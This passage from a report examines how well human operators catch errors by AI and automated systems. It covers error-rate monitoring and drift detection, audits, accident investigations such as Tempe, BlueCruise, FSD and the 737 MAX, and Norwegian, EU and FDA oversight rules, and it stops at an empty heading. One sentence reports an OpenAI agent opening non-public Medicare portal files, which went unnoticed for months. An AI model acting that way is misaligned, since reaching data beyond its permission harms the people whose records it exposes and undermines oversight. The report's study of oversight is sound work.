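Averages also hide local failures. Suppose a rare type of rock accounts for one-tenth of the outputs, and the error rate for that rock jumps from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 1.9%, so the chart with 200 checks takes more than five months to signal the change. If the company counts errors separately in the 20 checked outputs from that rock and sets an alarm at two errors, the average delay is about 1.7 months, and the chance of a false alarm is 1.8% a month.

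However, the company doesn't know in advance which type of rock will cause trouble. If it runs ten such charts at once, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 16% a month.

### Adding up small excesses

An ordinary control chart looks at each month separately. Four months with 4, 5, 4 and 5 errors would not trigger an alarm at six, although together they are strong evidence that something has changed. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

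new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + errors this month − 3)

The number 3 is midway between the 2 errors expected at the old rate and the 4 expected after the doubling. The score usually drops back to zero at the old rate, but tends to rise by one a month after the doubling. If the alarm is set at a score of 4, it goes off in the third of the four months above, because the first three months give scores of 1, 3 and 4.

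With 200 checks a month, this chart detects the doubling after 4.2 months on average, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary chart, and gives a false alarm about every seven years instead of every five. Both improvements are small because the charts use the same 200 checked outputs, which contain limited information.

### Drift detectors on real data

Chest X-rays from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic are an unusually clear test of drift detection because it is known when the patients changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that checked for 14 findings. The model's average AUROC barely changed when the first wave arrived. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones picked up the change after a delay.

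Accuracy on those 14 findings may really have been stable, so this result does not necessarily mean that accuracy monitoring failed. The detector showed that the patients were different, which is a good reason to test the model again, but not that the model had become worse. The correct answers came from a program that read radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote about the new disease could also have affected the accuracy figures.

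The tests with artificial drift show how much data such detectors can need. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images, the detector never found a significant change, even when they replaced half of them, but with 4,000 it found one once they had replaced 40%. Collecting 4,000 X-rays may take a large hospital days and a small one months. The detector was also more sensitive to some patient groups than to others. It found a change when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%.

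Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a similar approach on stored records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether patients would die within two weeks. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no significant shift, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A shorter window can keep a brief change from being diluted, but it may contain too few cases to reveal a small one.

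Some of the most damaging shifts at these hospitals came from changes in laboratory testing. After staff changed how often they ordered two blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third test caused no detectable shift. In a simulation on past data, retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift improved the model's predictions during the pandemic.

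Drift detectors can also raise false alarms when they have few records to work with. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without any drift. The population stability index, a widely used measure, gave a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records. With 150 records a day it gave about 12 false alarms, and with 250 fewer than one. A company with few outputs a day could easily conclude that its detector was broken and switch it off.

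Singh then gradually shifted people's ages upwards. For the largest shift, 20 years, the best detector raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Another detector almost never reacted to any shift. These results come from one dataset with drift in a single input, so a company can't assume that the same detector would be best on a rig.

Singh also recommends stricter limits when a company tests many inputs at once. This makes sense, because 14 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. But Singh's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with the ordinary and the stricter limits, so they don't show how much the stricter limits help.

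### Auditing what operators accepted

None of these signals measures how many wrong outputs operators accept. A drill with planted errors can measure the miss rate in a staged situation. To estimate this rate directly in normal service, someone has to check a random sample of accepted outputs.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 outputs a year and operators override 300. The company checks all 300 and finds that 60 were wrong. It also checks a random one-tenth of the 9,700 accepted outputs and finds 4 wrong ones, which suggests about 40 among all the accepted outputs. The operators therefore caught 60 of roughly 100 errors, a miss rate of about 40%. They also rejected 240 of roughly 9,900 correct outputs, a false-doubt rate of about 2.4%.

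Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 15% to 63%, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor between 6.5 and 1.6. If the company found the same proportions four years in a row, the interval would narrow to about 28% to 52%. The first year's audit is still useful because its interval excludes the 10% miss rate that an analyst might have assumed.

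The auditors should not know what the AI recommended. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. Auditors who see the suggestion first may repeat the operator's mistake, which would make the miss rate look lower than it is. For the same reason, a company can't audit only the cases where the operator and the AI disagreed, because both may have made the same mistake in cases where they agreed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest plotting how often auditors disagree with an automated grader on a CUSUM chart, but have not tested this.

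The audited sample also has to change when use changes. Kore and colleagues warn about hospitals that keep auditing the same mix of patients after the real mix has changed. In the earlier example of the train's obstacle detector, the error rate rose from 6% to 10% on a foggier line. An audit that kept the old share of foggy journeys would still show an error rate of 6%.

Audits matter most where no operator reviews the output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI clear normal X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, because staff report too few problems with medical devices for a hospital to rely on incident reports.

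### Limiting harm before the alarm

In the example with 1,000 outputs a month, the alarm comes after nearly five months on average, and by then the doubled error rate has produced about 47 extra wrong outputs. If operators miss 10% of them and every missed error is dangerous, this leads to nearly five extra accidents. An automatic shutdown that shares no faults with the AI system and fails 1% of the time reduces this to about one extra accident in 21 such declines.

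Monitoring alone cannot achieve this. Even with 800 checks a month, the average delay is 1.6 months, and the same calculation without the shutdown gives about 1.6 extra accidents. If wrong advice can kill, the company needs a safeguard that works on the first wrong output. Where no automatic shutdown is possible, Markussen and colleagues point to operational restrictions, such as keeping people out of dangerous areas while equipment is moving. These protect people even if nobody has noticed that the AI system is wrong.

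When the safeguard triggers a shutdown because operators accepted bad advice, the company learns of an error that its people missed and doesn't have to wait for the next audit to find it. If such shutdowns become more frequent, the model may have become less accurate or the operators less watchful, and the company has to investigate either way.

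## What accident and incident investigations show

When an error gets past the operator and every other safeguard, investigators can reconstruct it in far more detail than routine monitoring provides. For each accident, they can ask what was wrong, what the operator could see, how much time was left, what independent information existed, and why the override failed or came late.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

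On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated driving system was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

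| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and holds back hard braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
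| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabeled the woman, it treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds before it detected that she was walking into the car's path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to prepare for this.

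Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second the operator got no alert, because Uber expected her to see the danger herself.

The operator could have seen the hazard, because streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. During the trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Someone steering an ordinary car could hardly do that without leaving the lane, so the automation made this degree of distraction possible.

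She did respond to alerts. Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But it could not warn her that it had misclassified a pedestrian. By the time it detected an emergency, a three-second response would have been too slow even if the alert had sounded immediately.

The car also had an independent safeguard, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But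 Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's safeguards on.

Uber had also weakened the human safeguards. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

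### Hands-free driving on the highway

The Tempe operator was a trained employee in an experimental car, but ordinary drivers now supervise automation in their own cars. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Ford's BlueCruise system was controlling steering and speed, while the driver was supposed to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

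The Fords' collision warning and automatic braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still drive at full speed toward a stopped car.

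In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the navigation system. The driver had received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash, according to CarComplaints' *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Even a brief glance ahead reset the monitoring camera's distraction timer. If such a timer sounds an alert after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and back for half a second will never hear it, despite watching the road only 11% of the time.

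In both crashes, the driver directly ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier. This suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided hitting them, though it may not have been easy. The cars ahead may have hidden the stationary vehicles from the Ford drivers until the last moment, and one of the drivers who swerved lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

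The San Antonio crash is better evidence of overreliance on automation than the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction that stemmed from overreliance. It named the driver's impairment from alcohol as the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash. She was also driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and had probably been using her phone. A car needs about 2.6 times as much braking distance at 72 mph as at 45 mph. She might well have crashed in a car without automation.

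### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, looks for defects that affect many cars. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that drives under the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. Separate software is supposed to recognise when glare, dust or fog has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the collision.

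Drivers can see fog or glare, which gives them a reason to take over before any alert. But these conditions also make it harder for them to see the vehicle ahead, so the driver and the cameras can fail together. The faulty shared pressure sensor posed the same problem. Until mid-2021, Tesla also used radar, which works in darkness and is much less affected by fog. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented these crashes.

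Tesla has since improved the detection software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, but it has not made a final finding of a defect.

NHTSA is also investigating reports that Teslas broke traffic laws while FSD was driving, for example by running red lights. By December 2025 it had counted 62 complaints. Many drivers involved in accidents told regulators the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026).

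However, drivers' accounts need checking, and overriding the software can itself cause an accident. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

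Later cases are less settled. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly US crashes in which Tesla's automation was reportedly on, and notes that the federal records are redacted. Confirming that the system was on would not establish that it caused a crash.

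### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The AI's role is much less clear in the reports about TruDi, a navigation system that helps surgeons locate their instruments during sinus operations. Its supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. In the roughly three years before the announcement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other harmful events, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, which republishes a Reuters investigation from February 2026.

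That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to more than 20. But if surgeons used the system five times as often after the change, the number of reports per operation would have risen less than twofold. Hospitals may also report more problems with a product once they know that it contains AI or that patients have sued. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautions that the FDA reports are incomplete and do not establish the AI's role.

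One patient, Fernihough, claims in a lawsuit that flaws in the AI-assisted guidance contributed to her injury and that Acclarent knew the results could be inaccurate. Acclarent denies this and says it only distributed the product. Its parent company, Integra LifeSciences, says no evidence links the AI to the injuries, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*.

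These reports show that people complained more often after the software changed, but not that machine learning was the reason. An investigator would need to know what position the screen displayed, where the instrument actually was, and whether the surgeon could have noticed the difference from the camera view or the anatomy. If the system stored its measurements, engineers could also run them through the old software. An error that appeared only in the new version would be strong evidence that the change caused it, though the engineers would still have to trace it to the machine learning.

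Recall records can't settle the question either, since, as noted earlier, they cover many faults that have nothing to do with AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, conventional software that followed written rules. It moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

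The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian aircraft, operated by Lion Air, the sensor in use was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees too high. As designed, MCAS responded to that reading by pushing the nose down, although the aircraft was flying normally.

The pilots could feel the aircraft pitch down and see a wheel beside them turn as the tail setting changed. But the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew seemed to face several problems at once. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The second sensor could have exposed the error, but the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft.

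The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, and each time it started again a few seconds later. The Ethiopian crew had instructions that Boeing issued after the first crash. They followed them and cut the electrical power to the tail mechanism, but at high speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. These pilots noticed the problem and tried to override it, so counting them as operators who missed an error would be misleading.

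Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots responding quickly. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The engineers had given pilots more credit than their own evidence supported, just as an analyst does when entering a risk reduction factor of 10 for an operator without measuring it.

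MCAS contained no machine learning, yet the accidents have much in common with those involving AI. In both, an automated system acted on wrong information about the situation, and people had little time to work out what was happening. The accidents fit the view of Markussen and colleagues that AI can aggravate a weakness that automation already had.

The Tempe crash was also partly a failure of ordinary engineering. The unstable labels may reflect the weaknesses of learned object recognition, but discarding the woman's earlier positions each time the label changed was a design choice, and so was the one-second delay. Uber corrected both after the crash.

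The repairs suggest that faults in learned systems can be corrected less directly than faults in written rules. Boeing's engineers could trace the wrong sensor reading through a written rule, then change the software to compare both sensors and limit how often it acted. Uber's engineers could change their rules in the same way, but no single line of code would make a learned system recognise every pedestrian with a bicycle. The accidents give more reason to maintain learned systems differently than to treat the operator's problem as new.

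### The errors that nobody investigates

Investigators study cases in which something went wrong, so they nearly always find an operator who missed the error or failed to correct it. Suppose drivers using one system catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, while drivers using another catch 900. The second group misses 100 times as many, yet an investigation of a single crash could produce the same findings for either system. Calculating a miss rate also requires a count of the errors that operators caught.

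Errors that operators catch often leave little trace. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the tail mechanism and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. Indonesian investigators found that the crew had not recorded the continuous stall warning or how they had stopped the tail movement. Maintenance staff and the next crew therefore lacked information that might have prevented the accident.

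Uber had a better source for its test cars, because operators who took over could mark on a tablet whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Such records let a company count at least some of the caught errors and examine them before anybody gets hurt. Takeovers alone still can't reveal errors that operators missed but that did no harm.

Hindsight can also mislead investigators, because someone who knows where the pedestrian was can easily underestimate how hard she was to notice. To guard against this in Tempe, the NTSB started counting the time an attentive driver would have had to notice her when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the impact. The radar had detected her earlier, but the car was still in a curve then, and drivers usually watch their lane in curves. Investigators also visited the site at night and found that people could see much more than the dark dashcam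 video suggested.

An investigator can partly correct for hindsight by finding out how others who didn't know the outcome handled the same situation. The drivers ahead of the two Fords and the earlier Lion Air crew provide such comparisons, but how one or two people did can't show how often others would succeed. The capsule experiment provides a better comparison because a group of students faced the same fault without the program.

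### Learning of an incident months later

An organisation can also be slow to discover what its AI system has done. SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

Car companies face delays as well. The fatal crash that NHTSA lists in the FSD investigation happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal reporting order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing its update to the visibility software the next day. NHTSA doesn't state when Tesla first learned of the crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

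The NTSB found a similar weakness at Ford. The cars sent data to the company but did not directly report events such as an airbag opening, and Ford was slow to learn of crashes involving BlueCruise. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. A company whose cars send it more data may therefore appear to have a more dangerous product simply because it learns of more crashes.

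### No reports from the Norwegian offshore industry

American regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driving automation, which gives them an incomplete count. Four such reports led to the FSD visibility investigation. Norway's petroleum industry had no comparable criteria for reporting AI-related incidents in 2025, according to Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, which is based on work presented that June. Havtil had received no reports of such incidents, had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies, and knew of none that had been investigated.

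It is unclear whether this has changed. Havtil's February 2026 order to Vår Energi concerned testing and use, not incident reporting.

A lack of reports may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recognised the AI's part. If the driller in the opening example follows a bad recommendation and gas enters the well, the crew may report a kick caused by mud that was too light. The AI system may never appear in the report unless the crew know to check its output and the company has stored it. If the driller notices the error and makes the mud heavier, there may be no report at all.

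Suppose that each AI-related incident has a 5% chance of reaching the regulator with the AI's role identified. After 20 independent incidents, there is still a 36% chance that the regulator has received no report identifying the AI's role. It takes 59 incidents to bring that chance below 5%. If companies identified and reported 90% of incidents, two incidents would be enough.

Havtil also found that many companies rely on people to monitor AI systems constantly and step in when the systems fail. To judge whether this works, these companies need records of the errors their operators caught and the errors they missed. Reporting criteria could cover both, along with what the AI system recommended, what the operator could see at the time, and how long the operator took to respond.

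## What audits and surveys find, and what the law requires

Havtil observed in audits and meetings that many companies rely on people to catch AI errors. This observation concerns how companies prepare for wrong outputs, so it can't show how many their operators miss. Most of the legal rules require a company to put a capable person in charge of an AI system, but they rarely require evidence that this person catches errors.

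### What Havtil found in its follow-up

The fullest account is a paper for the ESREL safety conference by Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who all work at Havtil. Many experts and managers told them that the AI systems in their projects would be safe because a human would always be there to notice a problem and step in. Many of them also seemed unaware of research on how people lose track of a process they only monitor. Human factors specialists took little part in the projects, and the companies had not adequately assessed whether operators might trust an AI system too much or too little.

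The projects involved some future users, but sometimes only late in the project, and these users tended to focus on normal operation. A driller who helps design the mud adviser's screen may make it convenient for everyday use, while nobody asks what it would show if the pressure estimate were wrong. Safety delegates, who represent the workforce on safety matters, were often absent.

Many developers were new to the petroleum industry, and their knowledge of major accidents varied greatly. Some didn't know that a company has to qualify new technology before using it, which means showing through tests that it meets the safety requirements. Lootz and colleagues mention models with test accuracies of 70%, 80% or 90%. At 90%, the drilling adviser in the earlier example would give 100 wrong recommendations a year instead of 10. With the same operator and shutdown, the company would have an accident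 every ten years instead of every hundred.

Companies also tended to assess one AI system and one user at a time, although a driller's cabin contains several systems and the driller works with other people. Suppose one project team installs an AI system that gives advice about drilling mud, and assumes that a pit-level alarm will expose bad advice. Another team installs an AI system that hides alarms it rates as unimportant. Each system may look safe in its own assessment, but the second can hide the alarm that the first depends on.

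Some suppliers did not tell buyers what digital technology a product contained or when they had updated it, and it was sometimes unclear who would maintain the system. A company that doesn't know which version it is running can't tell whether an update has made errors more frequent.

These findings draw on audits and meetings since 2018, commissioned studies and published research. Lootz and colleagues do not give the number of projects they examined or the share with each weakness. Havtil chooses its audits by risk, so it may see worse projects than average, but companies may also show a regulator their best work. The paper is therefore good evidence that the weaknesses exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Lootz and colleagues did meet developers who knew major-accident risk well and wanted to qualify their systems properly. Developers disagreed about language models that answer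 questions from company documents. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed their use in high-risk work because invented details could distort safety-critical information.

Havtil later reported, in its review of 2025, that the industry was maturing in its responsible use of AI and that safety levels were stable and high. The safety figures can't show whether AI use has improved, since they count events such as leaks and well control incidents, and the industry has no criteria for reporting AI's part in them. The industry may be improving, but in slides from February 2026 titled *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, Lootz (2026) still listed missing risk assessments, AI systems that companies had not qualified, and somewhat unclear plans for maintaining models.

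### What organisations say they check

Surveys can give percentages only for what organisations report about themselves. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed hospitals' survey answers from 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients. This means about a quarter of all the hospitals were using models they had not tested this way.

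A hospital that answered yes may have tested its model only once, which would not reveal a later decline. The 61% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share that keeps checking accuracy on local data.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) reports that in 74% of the deployed AI agent systems it studied in industry, the developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Most of these systems are not safety-critical, so the figure doesn't describe practice on rigs or in hospitals. It does suggest that the confidence in human checking that Havtil encountered is common in other industries too. The study did not measure how many errors human checking catches.

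Agents can also give people more to check than they have time for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking every request takes nearly seven hours. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's responses to train the next version, so careless approvals could reinforce the agent's mistakes. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns programmers and office workers.

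### Norway's existing rules

In May 2025, Havtil wrote to oil companies, rig owners and onshore plants about how existing safety regulations apply to AI. The letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), creates no new duties. Norwegian petroleum rules mostly state what a company must achieve and let it choose the technology, so they cover AI without mentioning it.

Several of the rules concern the operator. The screen must make the limits and uncertainty of the AI system's results easy to understand, and let the user act quickly in both normal and critical situations. The company must have enough competent people to monitor the process, and must give them training and drills with the AI system. If the company doesn't know enough about how a solution affects safety, it must choose one that reduces the uncertainty.

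The rules also require a company to have a maintenance programme that monitors the AI system's performance and corrects faults and biases throughout the system's life. Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must remain independent of other systems even if they contain AI.

Two of the rules come close to requiring proof that operators catch errors. Under the first, a company must define performance requirements for the technical, operational and organisational parts of each barrier, and the official guideline describes these as "verifiable requirements". If a company counts on the driller to catch wrong pressure estimates, that detection is part of a barrier, and the company should be able to state how many errors the driller may miss and how it would check this. This is an interpretation, because Havtil's letter doesn't mention a miss rate, but it follows closely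 from the wording.

The second is the rule on qualifying new technology. Havtil expects tests to cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation, and to measure how people, AI and the organisation perform together. A company that tests only the model, or tests operators only with correct advice, would not meet these expectations. Havtil's order to Vår Energi concerned the same kind of duty.

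The regulator's questions are less demanding. Lootz's slides list Havtil's questions about AI systems for detecting equipment failure early, including how easily staff can understand the results and discover errors in them. A company could answer that question with an opinion or with the results of a drill that used planted errors.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For the drilling adviser, the supplier would be the provider and the drilling company the deployer.

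The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system in a safe state. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

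Awareness may do little to prevent the errors, since many students in the capsule experiment followed the wrong diagnosis despite a clear warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer largely decides a driller's workload and shift length.

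The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a strict authority some basis for demanding proof that human oversight works. The amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires a provider's technical documentation to demonstrate compliance with the design requirements, including Article 14. But Article 14 sets no miss rate and prescribes no test with operators, so a provider could argue that it complies because the screen shows the relevant information and the stop button works.

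The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate checks reduce the dependence that Swain and Guttmann warned about, but here too the Act doesn't set how many false matches the checkers must catch.

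The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. But a deployer can give a driller training and authority without finding out how many wrong outputs the driller accepts.

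Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short if the correct answers take a year to arrive, because the company would already have deleted the outputs it needs to check.

The European Commission's *Article 72* makes providers responsible for monitoring their systems after sale. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and evaluate whether it still meets the design requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, on human oversight, so the monitoring should also cover whether people can still oversee the system effectively. A provider can judge this only if it learns which outputs operators accepted and which of those were wrong, and much of that information belongs to the deployer. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the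 system interacts with other AI systems, which Havtil found companies were neglecting.

The European Commission was going to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, but providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also postponed the main duties:

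| AI system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028, though the Commission may limit some design duties where those laws protect people equally well |
| Machinery | Not directly; the machinery rules must reflect Articles 14 and 72 by 2 August 2028 |
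| Aircraft and road vehicles | Not directly; sector rules must take the design requirements into account |

The new dates don't cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so it will have little practical effect until they do.

Systems already in service when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that freezes its model in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years while operating conditions become less like the training data. It is less clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

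Lootz and colleagues expect offshore AI to count as high-risk because energy production is critical infrastructure, but the Act's list covers running a gas or electricity network more directly than drilling for oil. A supplier might also say that its adviser only optimises performance. The amendment excludes such systems from the definition of a safety component if they have nothing to do with safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger people. An adviser that can recommend a dangerously light mud would therefore be hard to exclude. Norway is not an EU member, so it also has to bring the Act into its own law.

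### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device may need new permission from the FDA, which would slow frequent retraining. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides such a plan into a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

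For example, a plan might allow a sepsis model to be retrained every six months. A new version could replace the old one only if, on a fixed test, it caught at least as many cases and raised no more false alarms. Extending the model from adults to children would fall outside this plan and need a new application.

The tests in such a plan mainly concern the device, so a more accurate version would pass even if nurses then trusted it so much that more errors reached patients. The FDA sometimes considers studies of clinicians working with and without a program, especially for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. These studies come closer to the proof in question, but an average over all scans can hide what happens when the program is wrong.

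The FDA has been less strict about monitoring AI devices in use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe how they would monitor a device's performance. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure performance in practice and detect drift, but said it was not setting new requirements. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this depends on somebody suspecting that the device played a part.

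A 2016 US law also exempts some advisory software from medical device regulation. One condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't require evidence that clinicians find the software's errors.

### Aviation writes its own rules

AI in aircraft falls mainly under aviation law. The 2026 amendment added the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation. That paragraph requires the Commission to take the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes rules for AI safety components. The Commission doesn't have to take Article 26 into account, so aviation law still governs an airline's duties towards its own pilots and controllers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation also keeps its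 own authorities and approval procedures.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made its first regulatory proposal on AI. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that the draft covers data-driven AI, from basic assistance to human-AI teaming, and that EASA gave the industry three months to comment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets general requirements for transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

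A proposal is not binding, and general requirements leave the important details to later rules. If EASA wants proof that pilots catch errors, simulators are a practical way to get it, because airlines already use them to test crews on failures. EASA could require manufacturers to plant wrong outputs in these tests and report how many crews notice them.

### The dispute over mandated oversight

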